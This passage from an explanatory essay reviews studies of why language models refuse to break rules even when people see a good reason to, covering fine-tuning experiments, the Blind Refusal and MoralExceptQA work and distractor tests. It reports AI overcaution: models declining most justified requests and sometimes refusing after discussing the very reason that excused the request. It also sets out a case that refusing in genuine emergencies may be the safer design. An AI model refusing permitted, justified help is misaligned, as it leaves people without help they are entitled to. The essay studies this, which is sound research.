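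Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers set most of the original models to a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. If 60 per cent of people refuse a request, a model that always refuses agrees with the majority but is still 40 points away from the human rate. This can't explain the refusals where large majorities of people said yes, but a model that refuses 100 per cent of the time may have only a weak preference for refusing.

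The human answers are also a debatable standard. The participants were lay people, and DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policy more closely. A bank may have good reasons to want a loan officer who never makes exceptions to the credit rules.

### What fifty examples can change

The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models, training them further on a small set of chosen examples. Some training sets contained only people's yes or no answers. Others also included their explanations, such as that a company should pay for damage in shipping. The table shows the average gap between each model's refusal rates and people's, in percentage points. For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned models on the explanations for one scenario and tested them on the other nine.

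| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| 303 yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations (50 for GPT-4o, 303 for Gemini) | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The figures for the fine-tuned GPT-4o models rest on only four or five training scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the rest as possible violations of its usage policies. The two columns also differ in how many explanations the models received, so they don't show whether explanations or quantity matters more. But both models moved much closer to human judgement, and the change carried over to situations that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

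Fifty answers with explanations, averaging about 18 words each, come to roughly 900 words. That is far too little text to teach a model what a hospice is, or why someone whose father is entering one has a better claim to an earlier flight than someone whose father is going on holiday. A model fine-tuned only on the price of flour would have seen nothing about hospices in that training. If it still favours the first traveller, as people do, it must have learned the difference before fine-tuning.

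The models therefore probably already represented these distinctions, but the distinctions had too little influence on the decision. However, damaged goods, illness and fainting are all common in text, so the experiment provides little evidence about considerations so obscure that a model might never have learned them.

### Discernment or general leniency

Fine-tuning might have made the models refuse less often, whatever the request. That alone would shrink the average gap between their refusal rates and people's a good deal. Suppose people refuse the six versions of a scenario 90, 70, 50, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A model that always refuses is 50 points away from them on average, while one that refuses half the time regardless of the details is only 20 points away.

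To check for this, DiSorbo and colleagues reordered the six levels in all 720 possible ways, so that the fine-tuned models' refusal rates were compared with human rates for the wrong versions. The correct matching fitted so much better than the others that they report a p-value of zero for both groups of models. Random leniency would fit equally well in any order, so the test rules out this simplest form of the objection.

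It leaves a subtler form standing. The original models may already have ranked the requests much as people do, with a general reluctance that kept nearly all of them on the side of refusal. If $s$ is the strength of the tendency to refuse, the probability of refusing can be written as

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

If $s$ is 8 for the most serious violation and 4 for the mildest, a model refuses 99.97 and 98.2 per cent of the time, respectively, and looks completely rigid. Subtracting 6 from both values of $s$ lowers the refusal rates to 88 and 12 per cent. A uniform shift towards leniency would therefore produce a pattern that looks human and passes the reordering test. The study did not run this test on the original models, and running them at temperature zero, as it did, would have hidden most of the ranking anyway.

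This subtler reading eases the worry about lost considerations, because it implies that the details already affected the models' tendency to refuse before any fine-tuning. But it also points to a risk in using the method, since a uniform shift would make a model more willing to break rules that deserve to be kept. The ten scenarios don't test for this because they include no separate set of such rules.

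### Reasons that models discuss and then set aside

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) did include rules that deserve to be followed. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule and collected answers from 18 configurations of recent models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4. In the control requests, the rule was fair and nothing excused breaking it. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule itself was bad, someone was applying it unfairly, or the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason to break it this once. Requests of this last kind are value exceptions in the sense used here.

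The models helped with 4.2 per cent of the control requests and 24.6 per cent of the others. They helped with 22.7 per cent of justified exceptions, the lowest rate among the four non-control groups. Many requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but when Pattison and colleagues excluded those, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the remaining requests that had a good reason behind them. The study had no human respondents for comparison. Instead, an automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

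Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests that had a good reason, compared with 8 to 11 per cent for the GPT-5.4 models. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the control requests, which had no good reason, so its higher rate partly reflects leniency rather than judgement.

In 57.5 per cent of the cases with a good reason, the response discussed whether that reason undermined the rule. Calculated from the published percentages, these responses helped the user only slightly more often than those that ignored the reason, about 26 per cent of the time compared with 23 per cent. These figures pool all the models, so the connection could be stronger within some of them. Human reviewers thought that GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, was too generous in counting them as having engaged with the reason.

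Even with a generous allowance for that, a large share of the refusals followed a discussion of the consideration that should have prevented them. Limited capacity could hardly have erased a consideration that the model had discussed in writing. But the user had mentioned it in the request, so these cases don't show that the models would have raised it unprompted.

### Finding the facts that matter

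Test cases usually supply the decisive consideration. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, MoralExceptQA, assembled from studies in moral psychology. It has 148 short cases about three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against jumping into the pool with a big splash. The model has to predict whether most people would accept breaking the rule.

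Jin and colleagues systematically varied the details of moral cases to create combinations that were unlikely to appear in any training text. In one case, 88 per cent of respondents would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5 per cent would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours. In another, 87 per cent think a man may paint over a mural by his neighbour's daughter if a stranger will otherwise kill his son. Their best method, which led the model InstructGPT through a series of moral questions, beat seven existing language models by 6.2 per cent on F1, a score that balances missed exceptions against false ones. According to DiSorbo and colleagues, earlier language models predicted the respondents' judgements at close to chance and often gave the same answer to every case.

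A case about a diabetic who needs sugar makes the important fact obvious. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who write test cases reveal which facts matter. They keep the obviously relevant details and leave out others, like the weather and the furniture. They use words such as "steal" and "save", and they end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that every detail in a short text is relevant. The pharmacy case has all these features and mentions little besides the child, the medicine, the lock and the deadline.

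To see how much this helps, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked both the models and lay people to list the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without being asked to agree with the verdicts. The analysis sets the lay people's score at zero and gives each model a score $\beta$. A model's answer beats the lay answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$.

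The first experiment used 12 published cases. One was the Heinz dilemma, which closely resembles the pharmacy case. Heinz's wife will die without a drug he can't afford, and the druggist won't lower the price. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying relevant features, which means assessors preferred its answer to a lay person's about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than lay people, and no model did significantly worse on any question.

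For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases with less loaded language and many irrelevant details. In one of them, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home with cluttered floors and three thin children in threadbare clothes. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The researchers never stated that the children may be neglected, and they included irrelevant details such as the rain, a passing train and the volunteer's height.

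Here Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored $-0.35$ on identifying relevant features, meaning its answers won about 41 per cent of comparisons with lay answers, down from 53 per cent on the published cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash won about 45 per cent and DeepSeek V3 about 47 per cent. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and a group of professional philosophers did not differ significantly from lay people. On giving reasons and drawing conclusions, no model was significantly worse than lay people in either experiment.

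These differences are modest, and the human standard was demanding because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but took the first answer from each model. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the decline between them. The change of cases might explain it, since the second set differed from the first in subject matter as well as in irrelevant detail, and most of its assessors lived in a different country. A better comparison would have presented the same dilemmas with and without the irrelevant detail.

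If the clutter caused the decline, the decline suggests a failure of recall more than a loss of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify relevant features when a case made them prominent, and its reasons and conclusions remained sound in the harder cases. Like the tests of factual recall, the experiment may understate the difficulty, because it asked the model directly which features were relevant.

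### Details that should not matter

Irrelevant detail can also change a model's choice when the decisive fact is stated plainly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as one about a quiet breakfast or a drunk man at a railway station, and had no bearing on the questions. In the clear-cut questions, one option was plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them.

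Without a story, Llama-3.2-3B gave the better option an average probability of 96 per cent. This fell to 67 per cent after an unpleasant story and to 76 per cent after a neutral one, so most of the drop came from having any story at all. Qwen3-4B's probability fell from 98 to 86 per cent after unpleasant stories but did not fall after neutral ones, which suggests that the unpleasantness itself had an effect. For the larger GPT-4.1, the probability fell only from 99.8 to 98.8 per cent.

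Interference could produce such results. The stories averaged more than 900 characters, while the questions were only a sentence or two, so the stories would have activated many additional features. A misunderstanding could also produce them, because the questions asked what "you" would do and the stories described what had just happened to "you". One of Qwen3-4B's written chains of reasoning included the possibility that an unpleasant experience with a roommate had left the user in a bad mood. The model was predicting a person's behavior instead of making the choice the researchers wanted to study.

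Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering reduced the effect. On a sample of 50 questions, unpleasant stories lowered its average from 95 to 88 per cent without reasoning, and from 99 to 98 per cent with it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context helped Qwen3-4B but not Llama or Gemma. Shaw and colleagues did not test people, but earlier psychological experiments found that unpleasant surroundings, such as lawnmower noise, make people less helpful, so the models may be no more distractible than people are.

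### Larger models and more examples

If limited capacity caused these failures, larger models should have fewer of them. Larger models do come closer to human judgement on common dilemmas. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, with people's choices about whom a vehicle should spare when it can't save everyone. The distance from human preferences was proportional to model size to the power $-0.10$, so it was about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation, and the test measured average preferences in stock dilemmas, so the result is weak evidence about rare exceptions.

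The evidence on harder cases shows no clear trend with model size. Unpleasant stories lowered Gemma-3's average by 14 percentage points at one billion parameters but only 2 points at four billion. Llama-3.2's average fell by 3 points at one billion parameters and 30 points at three billion, though the smaller Llama had chosen the better option only 65 per cent of the time to begin with, so its average had less room to fall. None of these models is large. Pattison and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 models of all the sizes they tested refused at about the same rate.

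Newer models may even follow rules more strictly than older ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 19 of 22 models favoured keeping the rule in the basic versions of its scenarios, and that for most developers this tendency was stronger in newer releases. Most models shifted towards breaking the rule when the researchers varied the consequences, emotions or relationships involved. These considerations could therefore still influence the models' choices, and it would be odd for capacity to become scarcer with each release, so changes in post-training are a more plausible cause of the growing strictness. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) likewise argues that post-training determines whether models act on their own moral judgement.

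None of these studies varied how often value exceptions appeared in post-training while holding everything else fixed. The fine-tuning of GPT-4o comes closest, but its two training sets differed in length and in whether they included explanations. Fifty examples were enough to change a large model's behaviour on familiar kinds of exception. It is unknown how the number of examples needed depends on model size or on the number of ordinary cases mixed in with the exceptions.

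### Four explanations for the same refusal

A model that leaves the medicine in the locked pharmacy may have dropped the feature that distinguishes this case from ordinary theft, misread that feature because of interference, or failed to retrieve a principle it has stored. Or it may have learned to follow rules even when it recognizes a good reason to break them.

That last possibility can be what the developer intended training to produce, whether or not one agrees with the choice. Someone who wants drugs can invent a dying child, and an assistant that reads only the message cannot check the story. A developer might reasonably prefer a system that sometimes refuses to help in a genuine emergency to one that anybody can persuade to help with a burglary.

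Behaviour can narrow these possibilities but not settle on one. If a hint gets the model to take the medicine, the model probably had not dropped the feature, but the hint might have prompted recall or strengthened a signal that interference had blurred. A model that describes the child's danger and then refuses is probably following a policy, although it might also represent the danger accurately in one layer and lose that information before it decides. Success is also ambiguous, since Grok 4 would get many exceptions right just by helping with so many requests.

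The explanations can also apply together. In the earlier set of 100,000 decisions about property, illness justified breaking the rule in ten. A network might recognize all ten but, because of interference, also mistake one ordinary case in a thousand for an emergency. It would then make about 100 mistakes by acting on the feature, compared with ten by always following the rule. Training with a loss that counts all mistakes equally would therefore lead it to ignore a feature it represents quite well, and an observer would see only strict obedience.
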